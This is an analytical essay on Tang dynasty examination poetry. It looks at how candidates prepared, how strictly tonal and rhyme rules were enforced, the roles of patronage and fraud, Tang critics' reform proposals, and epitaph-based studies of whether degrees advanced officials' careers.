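The hints are skilful but not subtle, and an examiner with several hundred poems to read must have come across many neglected plants and patches of shade. A candidate could plan in advance to end with a plea, but he still had to find one that fitted the topic. Wang Chuo's insects belong to early spring, and Lü Wen writes about the indigo plant throughout. Qian Qi's lines about the empty river and green peaks contain no plea, which may be part of why readers remembered them.

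The rhyme schemes of rhapsodies were also predictable. 董 found that when examiners set eight rhymes, four were level and four oblique in nearly 70 per cent of cases. Examiners seem to have looked for old sayings with this balance, and candidates most often arranged the rhymes so that level and oblique alternated. A candidate could therefore practise the most likely scheme before he knew the topic. 董 attributes the regularity to a general Tang liking for harmonious sound, which examiners and candidates shared, so it is not evidence that candidates had been drilled.

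### Reading or rehearsal?

Vedal (2015), in *Never Taking a Shortcut*, argues that an examination poem was meant to show competence and familiarity with the literary tradition more than poetic brilliance. In the passage that Yun quotes, he calls the poem an extension of the masked-text paper, testing knowledge of literature as the masked text tested knowledge of the classics. If he is right, the proper way to prepare for the poem was to read widely for years, and a phrase book helped candidates appear to have done so.

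In the 740s, as the poem was becoming a fixed part of the jinshi examination, the heads of the imperial academy and the palace library directed Rui Tingzhang, a student at the academy, to compile an anthology of recent verse, the *Guoxiu ji*. Cai (2021), in *唐代《國秀集》詩律探微*, sees a direct connection between the anthology and both the schools and the jinshi. Cai analysed the tones of its more than two hundred poems and found that they agree closely with the early manuals while leaving poets considerable room for choice. A student who read the collection was therefore learning the patterns he would need in the examination while reading some of the best poetry of his time.

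It is seldom possible to tell from a finished poem which sort of preparation the candidate had done. Chen Feng's topic, the lovable winter sun, comes from the *Zuo Commentary*, one of the longest of the classics, in which a speaker compares a minister of the state of Jin to the sun in winter. Chen wrote that "a minister of Jin was once compared to its virtue". Yu Chengxuan left the minister out of his poem on the same topic, though he may have known the passage. Chen may have read the whole *Zuo Commentary*, or he may equally have found the minister in a list of useful allusions to the sun and written the same five characters.

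## Did keeping the rules decide who passed?

Yun checked twenty-eight well-known Tang examination poems against five rules of length, rhyme and tone, and only twelve followed all five. If examiners rewarded correct form above everything else, successful candidates should have written correct poems.

| Rule | Poems that broke it, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Twelve lines, and therefore six rhymes | 9 |
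| Five syllables in each line | 0 |
| Level rhymes throughout | 1 |
| Tonal pattern | 11 |

By Yun's count, eight of the eleven poems with tonal faults had them in only one line. Yun concludes that candidates could pass without keeping every rule and that examiners forgave small mistakes. Kwang, whose work Yun summarizes, estimated in 2004 that more than 80 per cent of Tang examination poems complied (Yun elsewhere gives the figure as 85 per cent). In Yun's own set, 43 per cent kept all the rules and 61 per cent kept the tonal pattern.

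### What counts as a mistake

Much of this gap may come from different definitions of a mistake. Yun's tonal check mainly tests whether the second and fourth syllables of each line contrast. Six of the eleven poems that fail it do so only in lines of the form L L O L O, which Wang Li listed as a recognised variant. If that form counts as correct, twenty-three of the twenty-eight poems (82 per cent) keep the tonal pattern.

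Two more poems have a good defence. Linghu Chu's one apparently faulty line contains *ling*, which was oblique when it meant "an order" but level when it meant "to make", as it does there. Bai Juyi's poem on grass includes the famous couplet "Wildfire cannot burn it out; the spring wind blows and it grows again". The fourth syllable of the first line is oblique where the pattern needs a level one, but Bai made the third syllable of the next line level to compensate. Poets accepted this as another way to save a line. That leaves three poems with real irregularities, by Zu Yong, Li Gong and Yu Chengxuan.

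Scholars disagree even about which lines are regular. Yu Chengxuan wrote on the lovable winter sun, the same topic as Chen Feng. Yun found only four regular lines in Yu's poem, but Jin (2023), in *唐代の「仄韻律詩」について*, a study of regulated verse with oblique rhymes, found all twelve regular, largely because Jin accepts the tone pattern L L O L O. Jin also found that the two lines fail to oppose each other in half of the couplets, and that one of the five links between couplets is wrong.

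This is somewhat circular, because modern scholars infer the permitted exceptions from what Tang poets did, so any common habit is likely to end up on their lists. But if a type of line appears in many poems by successful candidates, it evidently did not stop them from passing, whether or not it was strictly correct.

The rules were also still changing. Cai (2019), in *唐、宋詩歌格律對「下三字」規範的進程*, traced the rules for the last three syllables of a line. Poets only gradually began to avoid three syllables of the same tone class in a row, and the rule that the third and fifth syllables should differ dates from the Song dynasty. Marking a Tang poem against the full later list will therefore turn up faults that Tang examiners were not looking for.

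An unusual length was not necessarily a mistake either. Of the nine poems without twelve lines, four have sixteen, four have eight and one has four. All three poems on the vision of Laozi have sixteen lines and both poems on blue and indigo have eight, so the examiners probably asked for those lengths. The two poems on welcoming spring are harder to explain, because one has sixteen lines and the other twelve.

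Yun's totals include only one poem with oblique rhymes, Li Gong's, but Yu Chengxuan's has them too. Such rhymes were rare, and Jin found them in only sixteen (3 per cent) of the 536 Tang examination and practice poems in a Qing collection. At least some candidates seem to have had a choice, since Chen Feng used level rhymes on the same topic, the winter sun. Zhang Zhongfang and Li Cheng also chose differently on a topic about bamboo.

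### The missing failures

Yun chose these twenty-eight poems because they are well known and well written, so they may be unlike the work of ordinary successful candidates. Very little of that work survives: candidates must have written tens of thousands of examination poems over a century and a half, but the Qing collection holds 536. The official registers of successful candidates are also lost. A reader's review on Douban, a Chinese book site, quotes Fu Xuancong as saying that neither the Tang nor the Song versions can be seen today. Historians depend instead on the lists that Xu Song pieced together in the Qing.

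Examiners may never have seen some of the surviving "examination poems". The 536 include papers from the ministry, the state schools and the prefectures, along with practice pieces. Bai Juyi's poem on grass is a doubtful case. It has eight lines, and in an old anecdote, reproduced in a Taiwanese school worksheet, Bai was an unknown candidate when he showed his poems to an older writer, Gu Kuang. Gu joked about Bai's name, which contains the words "live" and "easy", saying that living in expensive Chang'an would not be easy, but he took it back after reading the lines about the wildfire. In this story Bai used the poem to get noticed, so its irregular line is poor evidence of what examiners would accept. The poem on jade-bearing water that Bai wrote for his jinshi examination in 800, which is also in Yun's set, keeps all five rules.

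The greatest difficulty in judging how much correctness helped is that almost all the failed papers are lost. Historians would need to know how often the men who failed had also kept the rules. Suppose a thousand men sat the examination, a hundred wrote poems that broke no rules, and all fifteen who passed came from that hundred. Every successful poem would be correct, but so would the poems of eighty-five men who failed, and something other than the rules would have decided which of the hundred passed.

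Anecdotes only partly fill the gap. According to Taiwan Today, an official named Kao rejected a man named Wang, who passed some years later. Wang wrote to Kao that he had once been ignorant of rhyme but had now caught up with him, and enclosed some poems to prove it. Wang either believed his rhymes had been the problem or thought it tactful to say so.

### Were examination poems stricter than other verse?

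Another approach is to ask whether poets followed the rules more carefully in the examination than outside it. Duanmu's *Tonal Requirements in Regulated Chinese Verse* reports Ripley's 1979 count of 464 regulated poems with five-syllable lines. Only two matched the basic patterns in every syllable. When Ripley allowed any tone in the first and third syllables, 120 poems matched, or 26 per cent. Duanmu's own count is less useful as a baseline because it covers only poems with seven-syllable lines.

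The seventeen poems that passed Yun's tonal check also keep the correct order of line patterns from one couplet to the next, so they would meet Ripley's relaxed standard. That makes the rate 61 per cent, against 26 per cent for ordinary verse, even though the examination poems were mostly longer and gave their writers more chances to make mistakes. Jin's figures also show higher rates for examination poems. Among 2,064 oblique-rhyme poems by forty-nine Tang poets, 21 per cent have only regular lines and 17 per cent keep the rules that join lines and couplets. For the sixteen examination poems, the figures are 31 and 25 per cent, but each difference amounts to only one or two poems.

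Vedal reached the opposite conclusion, arguing in the passage Yun quotes that the relaxed prosody of ordinary Tang verse was "not noticeably stricter in an examination setting". Vedal cites lines such as L L O L O and L O L O O, and poems that use the same word twice. Even Qian Qi repeated *bu* ("not") in lines 4 and 11. Yun adds the example of Wang Jiyou, who came first in his examination but took one of the four rhymes in his poem on indigo from a different category.

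The comparison with Ripley suggests that Vedal is wrong about strictness, if Yun's famous poems are at all typical. Vedal's larger argument, that the poem tested competence and reading, can still hold, because a candidate could show both while repeating a word or using a loose line. On this view, gross errors would have ruled out a candidate because they suggested ignorance, but an examiner would have had no reason to prefer a faultless poem to one with a single small fault.

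Kwang explained the exceptions differently, as the decisions of particular emperors and examiners, and this fits the two most famous of them rather well.

### Zu Yong and Li Gong

Zu Yong's topic was "Looking at the remaining snow on Zhongnan", a mountain range south of the capital. The *Nanbu xinshu*, a collection of anecdotes from the early Song, is Yun's source for the story. The examiner had told the candidates to write a poem of the standard kind, and Zu Yong handed in twenty characters:

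| Line | Tones | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L L L O O | Zhongnan's northern slopes are fine; |
| 2 | O O L L L | heaped snow floats at the edge of the clouds. |
| 3 | L O L O O | Above the woods the clearing sky is bright; |
| 4 | L L L O L | in the city the evening cold deepens. |

In the best-known version of the story, somebody asked him why he had stopped there, and he replied that the meaning was complete. The examiner passed him with a good mark.

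The poem is less irregular than it looks. Line 3 has an oblique fourth syllable, but line 4 compensates with a level third, as in Bai Juyi's couplet. The three level tones at the end of line 2 broke a rule not yet fully established. The poem's length is the real violation, but Zu Yong's degree is traditionally dated to the 720s, when the poem was not yet a fixed part of the examination and twelve lines may not have been a firm requirement. The story also appears in the *Nanbu xinshu* some three centuries later, and it adds to the reputation of a poem that readers already admired. If it is true, an examiner had a clear reason to reject a candidate but passed him because the poem was good.

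Li Gong's case is better documented. In 837 Emperor Wenzong asked for examination poems in the style of the Qi and Liang, the southern dynasties under which poets had first experimented with tone. Zhong, in *Rediscussion on the ″Qi Liang Style″ in the Test Poetry*, attributes the order to the emperor's political ideals, his wish to end abuses in the examinations and his fondness for older literature. The style typically had oblique rhymes, a loose tonal pattern and parallel couplets. Zhong adds that the emperor wanted fresh, elegant poems more than exact copies of Qi and Liang verse.

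The topic was "Rainbow Skirt and Feather Robe", a famous piece of court music from the reign of Emperor Xuanzong. Li Gong's poem opens with the peace of the Kaiyuan period and ten thousand states celebrating a year of plenty. It ends by praising the reigning emperor for knowing how to carry on what was good. All six rhymes are in the departing tone. Yun counts three lines that break the tonal pattern, while Jin counts only one. Jin also finds the tones opposed in every couplet, although two of the five links between couplets fail.

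Li Gong came first with a poem that broke some of the ordinary rules but kept most of them. The emperor's surviving instructions show that he was doing what that year's examination asked for, so his success does not prove that rules did not matter. His family and character may also have helped. Fan Shu, who collected stories about poets in the ninth century, writes that Li Gong belonged to the imperial clan and that the examiner, Gao Kai, commended his character as well as his verse.

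Fu Xuancong suggested that the Qi and Liang style was the general standard for examination poems, which would excuse many of their irregularities. Li Dingguang replied in 2006 that it applied only under Emperor Wenzong. But Jin dates fourteen of the sixteen oblique-rhyme poems to before Wenzong's order, so the order cannot explain them. Fu's view also has a problem, since the other 520 poems in the collection have level rhymes and the Qi and Liang style was therefore hardly the usual standard.

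### Names, patrons and scrolls

Examiners in the regular examination could see whose paper they were reading, since officials didn't begin covering the names until the Song. An examiner might already have heard of the candidate, met his family or read his other work. Victor Mair's 1978 article on presented scrolls and Oliver Moore's 2004 book on Tang recruitment show how much this prior knowledge mattered.

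A presented scroll was a collection of a candidate's best writing, which he sent to well-placed people in the months before the examination, hoping they would mention him to the examiner. Bai Juyi's visit to Gu Kuang shows how this worked when it went well. A candidate who knew nobody in the capital could still leave a scroll at an influential man's door, but he could not make the man read it.

Examiners sometimes asked for earlier work. In the early 740s Wei Zhi, then vice-minister of Rites, thought that his predecessors had missed much of the talent by passing or failing men on a single performance. According to the *Old Tang History*, he had candidates hand in their old writings and say what they wrote best, tested them in that first, and then held the usual examination. This was a sensible way to choose between candidates whose poems were equally correct, because earlier work gave the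 examiner far more to read than sixty characters written under pressure. However, he could not be sure that the candidate had written it without help.

Patronage could also settle the result before the examination began. The *Tang zhiyan*, a tenth-century collection of stories about the examinations, describes how Du Mu passed in 828. The examiner, Cui Yan, was at a farewell banquet before leaving to hold the examination in Luoyang. The scholar Wu Wuling arrived with Du Mu's rhapsody on the Epang Palace, read it aloud and asked Cui to put its author first. The first four places were already taken, so they settled on fifth. When other guests objected that Du Mu was careless in his conduct, Cui said he had given his word.

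Du Mu became one of the finest poets of the century, and the rhapsody is still famous, so Cui did reward a talented writer. But Cui had promised at least five places before the examination began, so Du Mu's examination poem can have had little effect on his rank.

The Douban review recounts two cases of outright fraud from 855, both from the *Old Tang History*. In the first, somebody leaked the questions for a higher examination that the Ministry of Personnel held for men seeking posts. The court demoted the official in charge and struck ten successful candidates off the list. In the second, three men forged government documents to get three candidates through the mingjing, for a bribe of 1,600 strings of cash.

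### The retest of 821

In 821 the court retested a group of successful jinshi candidates. The *Old Tang History* tells the story in its biography of the examiner, Qian Hui, the son of Qian Qi. Before the examination, the chief minister Duan Wenchang and the court academician Li Shen each wrote to Qian Hui to recommend a candidate, but both candidates failed. Fourteen men passed, including Zheng Lang, whose brother was a prominent official, a son of the statesman Pei Du, one senior official's son-in-law, and another's younger brother.

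Duan was furious. He told Emperor Muzong that the fourteen, young men from powerful families, had little ability and had passed through influence. The emperor consulted Li Shen and Yuan Zhen, who agreed with Duan, and then ordered a new examination under Wang Qi and Bai Juyi. The candidates had to write a rhapsody on pipes of solitary bamboo and a poem on the line "Birds scatter and the last blossoms fall".

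| Result of the retest | Men |
|---|---|
| Passed, with work judged roughly competent | 3 |
| Passed by special favour of the emperor (Pei Du's son) | 1 |
| Lost their degrees | 10 |

The emperor sent Qian Hui to govern a distant prefecture. Friends urged Qian to defend himself by producing the letters from Duan and Li, but he refused and had them burned. The emperor also ordered the ministry to go back to the rule of 737 and send successful compositions for a second reading, so the check had evidently lapsed.

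In his edict, the emperor complained that the candidates' language and metre were poor and that they did not know what the pipes were. The pipes belonged to the sacrifices to heaven, and the topic came from the *Rites of Zhou*. This supports Vedal's view that a composition was partly a test of reading. The topic was also hard, because the *Rites of Zhou* was one of the books that Li Yuancui had found hardly anyone studying a century earlier.

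Bai Juyi asked the emperor to be lenient with the ten men who had passed the ministry's examination but failed the retest. He explained in a memorial that candidates at the ministry could normally use books and work through the night, which gave them time to think and kept them from making mistakes with characters. At the retest, they could not consult any text and had only as long as it took two candles to burn.

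Some of the original fourteen would probably have failed a second examination even under the same conditions. When an examiner takes one or two men in a hundred, many of those he rejects are nearly as good as those he passes, and a new topic on another day will change the order. The retest makes it unlikely that the fourteen were the best writers of that year, and given their families, Duan's charge of favouritism is believable. But luck and a harder examination could account for part of the result. To separate these causes, Wang and Bai would also have had to test some of the unsuccessful candidates, and mark all the papers without knowing whose they were. The emperor did not ask for this, and the two men whose patrons had started the affair did not sit the retest.

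## What did Tang critics object to, and what did their reforms achieve?

Complaints about ornate writing in the jinshi examination predate its use of poetry. In 648, Wang Shiming failed two admired stylists on their policy essays, the format that later critics recommended as the useful alternative to poetry. The examination had no literary paper until 681.

Over the next two centuries, critics made three different charges, often in the same paragraph:

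- Poetry measured the wrong thing, because a man who wrote well could not necessarily govern.
- Poetry used up years that candidates should have spent on the classics, history and law.
- No written test could show whether a man was honest.

These charges need different remedies. If poetry measures the wrong ability or wastes candidates' time, the court can test a different kind of writing. But if writing can't reveal character, the court has to ask people who know the candidate instead. Wang would have rejected that last charge, since he thought he could judge two men's character from their prose.

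### Plants and mist

The best-known complaint is a memorial by an official named Liu Xiao, which Du You preserves in the *Tongdian*. Liu wrote that because the state ranked men by their writing, the whole empire chased literary skill and neglected conduct. He complained that candidates wore themselves out writing about plants, trees, mist and clouds. He added that reciting ten thousand words a day had nothing to do with government, and that some men won the top grade in the morning and faced criminal punishment by evening.

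Liu did not object to poetry itself. He wrote that ancient rulers had collected songs to learn about the people's customs, and that those songs had moved loyal ministers and dutiful sons. He wanted the emperor to put virtue first and skill second, and expected candidates to change in response because, he reasoned, men run after fame as water runs downhill. He did not explain how examiners would recognise virtue. Du You records no response to Liu's proposal.

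The date of Liu's memorial matters, but it is uncertain. Du You gives the first year of the Shangyuan era, a name two emperors used, so the year could be 674 or 760. He placed the memorial among papers from Gaozong's reign, which implies 674. But Liu calls the Ministry of Rites the gate through which the state chose its scholars, and that ministry took over the examinations only in 736. Jinshi candidates also had no literary paper in 674. However, 北川's *『通典』編纂始末考*, a study of how Du You compiled the encyclopaedia, dates the start of his work to between 766 and 779. A memorial from 760 would then have been fairly recent, and it would be odd for him to misdate it by eighty-six years. Even so, 760 is more likely, because a compiler can easily confuse two eras with the same name, while Liu could hardly have described an arrangement sixty years before it existed.

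Liu's complaint about mist and clouds was not new. Under the Sui, an official named Li E had complained to Emperor Wen that writers filled boxes and desks with nothing but moon, dew, wind and clouds. The emperor banned ornate language in official documents, and a prefect got into trouble that same year over a flowery memorial. Because the complaint was a stock one, Liu's wording is weak evidence of what candidates wrote in his own day. It may still be accurate, since surviving examination poems do contain plenty of weather and vegetation.

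### Would a great poet make a good minister?

Xue Qianguang, a junior remonstrance official, argued more carefully in 692 that writing and governing were separate abilities. Yue Guang, a third-century statesman, had needed the poet Pan Yue to write for him. Emperor Wu of the Han greatly admired Sima Xiangru's rhapsodies and summoned him to court, but never gave him one of the highest offices. Xue wrote that if the state chose men by their essays, the poets would all outrank the ministers.

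He made the same point about soldiers. The army tested archery, but when attendants offered the ancient general Wu Qi a sword before a battle, he told them that a general's job was to make decisions in a crisis, not to use a single sword.

These examples show that literary talent was not enough for high office, but not that it was useless there. Xue picked men who had literary talent or the ability to govern, but not both, and a defender of the examination could have picked others who had both. His argument also counted against the policy essay, because a man may write well about government without being able to govern.

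Xue therefore wanted to try candidates out in real posts and allow time to investigate their work. He also wanted to revive a Han rule that gave sponsors lifelong responsibility for the men they recommended. The court would reward sponsors whose men did well and punish the others. Tang law already penalised officials who nominated unworthy men, but Xue said that in practice local approval meant little more than asking the village head, and that even men with criminal records could buy it.

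Du You does not say what became of Xue's proposal, but he describes some successful recommendations from the following years. In 700 Empress Wu told each chief minister to name one man for a post in the central administration, and Di Renjie named his own son, who did well. Di also kept recommending Zhang Jianzhi, an elderly provincial official. Zhang became chief minister in 704 and helped force the empress from the throne the next year. But these senior ministers were choosing among men they knew, which is much easier than assessing a thousand strangers.

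In 715 Zhang Jiuling, later a chief minister and famous poet, complained that the state decided men's worth by "one poem and one judgment". He was writing about the selection of officials for posts, and wanted prefects to examine local men first and to be graded on how many of those men the capital accepted. He also wanted to stop men from reaching the highest offices without serving in the provinces. According to *bureaucratic appointments, in T'ang dynasty*, a draft English translation of Tang memorials, an edict based on his recommendation reserved certain senior vacancies for former prefects. The edict did not change the tests.

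### The proposal of 763

The most ambitious attack came in 763, when Yang Wan, then vice-minister of Rites, proposed replacing both the jinshi and the mingjing. The rebellion that the frontier general An Lushan began in 755 had ended that year, after driving the court out of the capital for a time.

Yang had passed the jinshi himself, and in 754 he was one of three men to succeed in a special palace examination in fine writing. In the memorial preserved in the *Old Tang History*, he complained that boys learned to recite contemporary poems and that grown men read only the collected works of various authors. He said they had never opened the Six Classics and neglected the histories. He blamed the composition and masked-text papers of about 680. He also objected to candidates putting themselves forward, which he thought rewarded pushiness.

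Under his plan, county magistrates would look for men known locally for good conduct and knowledge of the classics and recommend them to the prefect. The prefect would test them and send the best to the capital, where they would answer twenty questions on the meaning of a classic and three on policy. This would address all three charges, since the candidate's neighbours would vouch for his conduct, he would study the classics instead of poetry, and the policy questions would test his grasp of government.

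When Emperor Daizong asked his officials for their views, Jia Zhi, a senior official and poet, supported Yang. He objected that examiners judged compositions by their tonal faults, and asked how that could show whether a man was able to improve the morals of the empire. He then blamed the rebellion on this sort of education, arguing that An Lushan would have found no support if the state had taught propriety and duty. This argument is greatly overstated, because An Lushan's power came from frontier armies, and very few of his soldiers had probably taken the poetry examination.

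Local recommendation requires candidates to live where people know them, but many educated families had moved away from their home districts. Jia Zhi therefore also wanted more schools.

Other officials worried about men already preparing for the old examinations. The chief ministers said these candidates had finished their training and could not change quickly. The emperor's academicians added that the jinshi was long established and that abolishing it suddenly would deprive men of their occupation. This was a fair point about people who had spent years learning what the state had asked them to learn, though it was not a defence of poetry as a test. The emperor kept the old examinations and allowed a category for recommended men alongside them.

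Yang did abolish two smaller categories in 764, one for boys under ten who knew a classic and the other for men known for devotion to their families. He argued that neither tested real ability. The second is awkward for his larger plan, because it was meant to select men for their conduct and Yang himself thought it had failed.

### Zhao Kuang's new examination

Zhao Kuang, a prefect and scholar of the classics who wrote some time after the rebellion began, listed ten abuses in the selection of officials. Only the first was about verse. He wrote that examiners judged candidates by their poems and rhapsodies, so candidates aimed at cleverness and beauty. In his view, this was useless in office, kept them from proper study and made them frivolous.

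Removing the poem would have left the other nine abuses in place. There were endless books to study and examiners set no limits, so candidates studied extracts and hoped for a lucky question. Mingjing candidates exhausted themselves memorising commentaries, knew nothing of current ritual and law, and as officials had to rely on what their clerks told them. Zhao summed this up by saying that men did not use what they studied or study what they used. His remark about the mingjing weakens the case against poetry, because candidates who studied the classics instead were no more useful.

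陈 notes that Tang examiners gave weight to the classics in every kind of exam paper, including poems and rhapsodies, so the charge that poetry drew men away from the classics also needs qualifying. But a topic taken from a classic hardly made candidates study the book as closely as Zhao wanted.

Several of Zhao's complaints concerned the time and money the examinations consumed. Candidates set out at the end of autumn and returned at the end of spring, giving them little time to study before they had to leave again. A few attempts could ruin a family, and poor men from distant prefectures might never reach the capital. He estimated that the yearly gathering brought tens of thousands of people and animals into a region that already imported its grain at great expense, and that seven or eight in ten candidates went home unsuccessful. He also repeated a popular saying that three or four in ten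 of those who sat the tests were not who they claimed to be.

Unusually, Zhao blamed the candidates' bad behaviour on the shortage of places. Men flattered patrons and slandered rivals because of their circumstances, he wrote, not because they were born that way. If he was right, competition caused some of the faults in jinshi graduates that critics blamed on poetry.

His new jinshi kept the idea of a composition but changed what candidates wrote.

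| | Jinshi of the 750s | Zhao Kuang's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Set reading | One major classic and the *Erya* | *Record of Rites*, *Documents*, *Analects*, *Classic of Filial Piety* and one history |
| Memory test | Masked text | None |
| Compositions | One poem and one rhapsody | Two pieces in practical forms, such as a memorial or a discussion, 500 to 600 characters in all |
| Policy | Five questions | Ten questions on the classics, history and current affairs, within one paper |
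| First test | Nomination by school or prefecture, then papers in the capital | Full papers in the prefecture, sealed and sent to the capital for marking, then a retest there |

Under Zhao's proposal, a composition with sound reasoning and elegant language would get the top mark, and one with sound reasoning in plain language would still pass. At the retest, officials would compare the handwriting with that on the earlier paper to catch impostors. Zhao would have allowed up to five hundred graduates a year across all the examinations.

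Zhao ended with a dialogue in which a sceptical official raises objections. The official defends the masked text as a test of thorough knowledge. Zhao answers that filling in words is easier than reciting a passage, and reciting it is easier than explaining it, so examiners should ask for the explanation. He also calls the masked text a task for children.

Zhao is less convincing when the official asks about good men who write badly and good writers who behave badly. He replies that neighbours and local officials know how a man behaves, so prefectural tests would allow some check on conduct. He adds that anyone of steady character should be able to manage the simpler papers. Simpler papers might reassure an honest man who wrote poorly, but they would not keep out a dishonest man who wrote well.

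The court did try something similar. According to the *New Tang History*, an eleventh-century official history, the examiner Zhao Zan replaced the poem and rhapsody in 781 with an admonition, a discussion, a memorial and an encomium. Three of these forms are on Zhao Kuang's list, so Zhao Zan may have known of the proposal, but the complaint was common enough by then that he could have reached the idea independently. Poetry had returned by 800 at the latest, when Bai Juyi wrote his poem on jade-bearing water.

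### Who would choose the candidates?

Shen Jiji, whose history of the jinshi put much of the blame on Empress Wu, thought the whole method of selection was at fault. In a proposal of 779 he wrote that a calm walk and slow speech were not virtue, beautiful writing was not talent, and years of service were not merit. The Ministry of Personnel relied on all three when it assigned posts. Shen wanted prefects and other regional officials to appoint their own junior staff, while the central ministries watched for abuses and punished them.

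The obvious objection to Shen's plan was favouritism. Shen answered that regional military and financial commissioners already chose their own subordinates, and he reckoned that seven in ten of these appointments were sound, even allowing for some personal favours. His figure was only an impression, but his evidence came from an existing system that people could examine, while most critics appealed to a distant golden age. The court did not adopt his plan.

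Officials had reason to be careful. After the Han fell, the state of Wei appointed local assessors to sort men into nine ranks, and Zhao Kuang himself acknowledged that great families took the high ranks and talented men from poor families were held back. But the fear of favouritism also did harm. In 667 the chief minister Li Anqi told Emperor Gaozong that whenever a senior official recommended somebody, others accused him of building a faction, so officials had learned to keep quiet.

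Liu Zhi, a guards officer whose essay Du You also copied, quoted an old saying that if men are chosen by their words, they will put everything into words, and if by their conduct, everything into conduct. Liu used this to argue for choosing by conduct. But an ambitious man can fake filial piety just as he can learn to write couplets, and a village would find it hard to prove he was faking.

Critics also tended to assume that men of letters behaved worse than other people. *汉魏六朝“文人无行”批评话语的形成与演化* (徐, 2021) traces this charge to the Eastern Han, more than five hundred years before the examination poem. Eastern Han critics accused writers of doing anything for office, while critics from the southern dynasties onward complained more of writers' arrogance. Shen's account of the jinshi was more balanced. He described candidates who swore secret oaths to help each other pass and circulated verses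 mocking their rivals, but he also wrote that the loyal, the worthy and the gifted all came from this examination, along with some scoundrels.

In 729 Yang Yang, the head of the Directorate of Education, told Emperor Xuanzong that more than two thousand men a year became eligible for office by routes other than the jinshi and mingjing examinations, over ten times as many as qualified through those examinations. He argued that if there were too many candidates, the state should reduce every category instead of singling out the men who had studied. The emperor agreed. Most men qualified through guard duty or clerical service, so even a poor test of learning might have looked good by comparison.

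### One examination without poetry

Reformers finally removed poetry under Emperor Wenzong, who reigned from 827 to 840 and worried that literary men did not understand the classics. The *Zizhi tongjian*, an eleventh-century chronicle, reports that in 833 the chief minister Li Deyu asked the emperor to follow Yang Wan's ideas and test jinshi candidates on essays of argument instead of poems and rhapsodies. That autumn, an edict ended the two literary papers, among other reforms.

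In the tenth month of 834, Li Deyu lost his position to his rival Li Zongmin. Before the month was over, the examination office asked to restore the poem and rhapsody, and the emperor agreed. The ministry held the jinshi examination in spring, so the reform can have affected only the 834 examination. That was far too short a time to change what candidates studied or to show whether essays would have produced better officials. The speed of the reversal suggests that the reform depended on Li Deyu's position.

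Li Deyu's motives are hard to separate from his background. He came from a great family and had no degree, while many of his opponents had risen through the jinshi. He later told Wenzong's successor that, without a degree, he ought not to criticise the examination. But he added that his grandfather, after passing it, had refused to keep the *Wenxuan*, the standard literary anthology, in his house. In the same conversation he argued that high office should go to the sons of high officials, because they had known the business of the court since childhood. Any examination open to outsiders would have fit poorly with that view, whether or not it tested poetry.

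Yet he did not despise literature. 許 (2019), in *班固漢賦學與唐代宰相賦學*, describes his lifelong attachment to the rhapsody and finds that he wrote mainly rhapsodies when he first lost the chief ministership. He had removed the form from the examination a year earlier. He may have valued rhapsodies and still thought them a bad way to choose officials.

Zheng Tan, who became chief minister in 835, wanted to go further and abolish the jinshi. He told the emperor that its graduates were mostly frivolous. He too came from a prominent family, and according to the Chinese Text Project Data wiki, he owed his first post, as a copyeditor, to the status of his father, a former chief minister. Zheng was a serious scholar of the classics and supervised a project to carve their text in stone, completed in 837. According to the *Old Tang History*, however, he could not write literary prose.

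Wenzong answered that every group, not only the jinshi, had both frivolous and steady men, and that he could not suddenly change an examination that had existed for two hundred years. He had his own complaints about its style, and in 837 he had the candidates write a poem in an older manner, but he kept both the degree and the poetry requirement.

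## Did the examination choose good officials or produce good poets?

Zheng Tan and Emperor Wenzong argued over whether jinshi graduates were frivolous, but neither offered figures. To settle the argument, they would have had to compare graduates with officials who held similar posts but had entered government by other routes, to see who taxed fairly, decided cases well and kept order. To test the complaint about poetry, they would also have needed the candidates' marks, to see whether better poets made better officials. Historians cannot make either comparison on a useful scale today, but they know what rank thousands of Tang men reached, which helps show who got ahead.

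### What the epitaphs record

Wealthy Tang families buried an inscribed stone with the dead. A man's stone gave his ancestry, offices and any examination degree. In *Social mobility in the Tang Dynasty as the Imperial Examination rose*, Wen, Wang and Hout (2024) studied 3,640 epitaphs of men who died between 618 and 907, with complete information for 2,636. They started from the historian Nicolas Tackett's database and checked each man's degree against other records. They scored his office from 0 (none) to 19 (the highest), with two points roughly equal to one of the nine Tang ranks. More than three in ten of the men had no office or no rank.

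Wen and colleagues used multiple regression, which estimates how rank varied with one characteristic among men who were alike in the others. They focused on whether a man had a degree, how high his father had risen, and whether he came from a prominent branch of an old aristocratic clan. They also allowed for his grandfather's rank, elite marriage ties, where the stone came from, when he was born, and which earlier dynasty his ancestors had served.

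| | Died before 690 | Died in 690 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the sample | 389 | 2,247 |
| Share with a degree | 7% | 17% |
| Points for prominent descent | 2.0 | −0.4 (no clear effect) |
| Points for a degree | −0.2 (no clear effect) | 1.9 |
| Points for each point of father's rank | 0.27 | 0.27 |

When Empress Wu's own reign began, a degree replaced good birth as the advantage worth about one full rank. In Wen and colleagues' decade-by-decade estimates, the value of a degree rose from about two points around the time of Empress Wu to about four at the end of the dynasty.

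The early figure for degrees is imprecise because only about 26 of the 389 men had one, and its margin of error includes the later figure of 1.9. The study therefore gives good evidence that a degree helped after 690, but much weaker evidence that it did not help before then.

A degree also seems to have made a man's rank depend less on his father's. Among men without a degree, each point of the father's rank added nearly 0.3 points to the son's. Among graduates it added about 0.08, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Neither a father's rank nor prominent descent predicted who would pass. This is surprising given the retest of 821, which involved fourteen well-connected graduates, and it suggests that such scandals were not typical. But everyone in the sample came from a family that could afford an inscribed stone, so the comparison is between more and less privileged members of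 the elite. Wen and colleagues also found weak evidence that marriage ties to the leading families helped candidates in the ninth century.

The study has a bigger limitation as evidence about the poem. Wen and colleagues count all examination degrees together, so a mingjing graduate who wrote no verse for the examiners counts the same as a jinshi. Their later group also includes men who took the examination decades before the poem became standard.

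### Did the great families keep their hold?

Tackett used the same kind of evidence to argue that the old elite survived almost to the end of the Tang. His book *The Destruction of the Medieval Chinese Aristocracy* (2014) draws on 2,231 epitaphs from 800 to 880. He found that the most powerful families lived in or between the two capitals, Chang'an and Luoyang, and married one another. He argued that they lost power when the rebel Huang Chao and later warlords killed many of them in the 880s.

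Mazanec (2015) reports in a review of the book that 79 per cent of ninth-century chief ministers, 85 per cent of chief examiners and 89 per cent of ministers of personnel had ties to this marriage network. A young man from these families could enter government by hereditary right, or sit an examination with better patrons than his rivals had.

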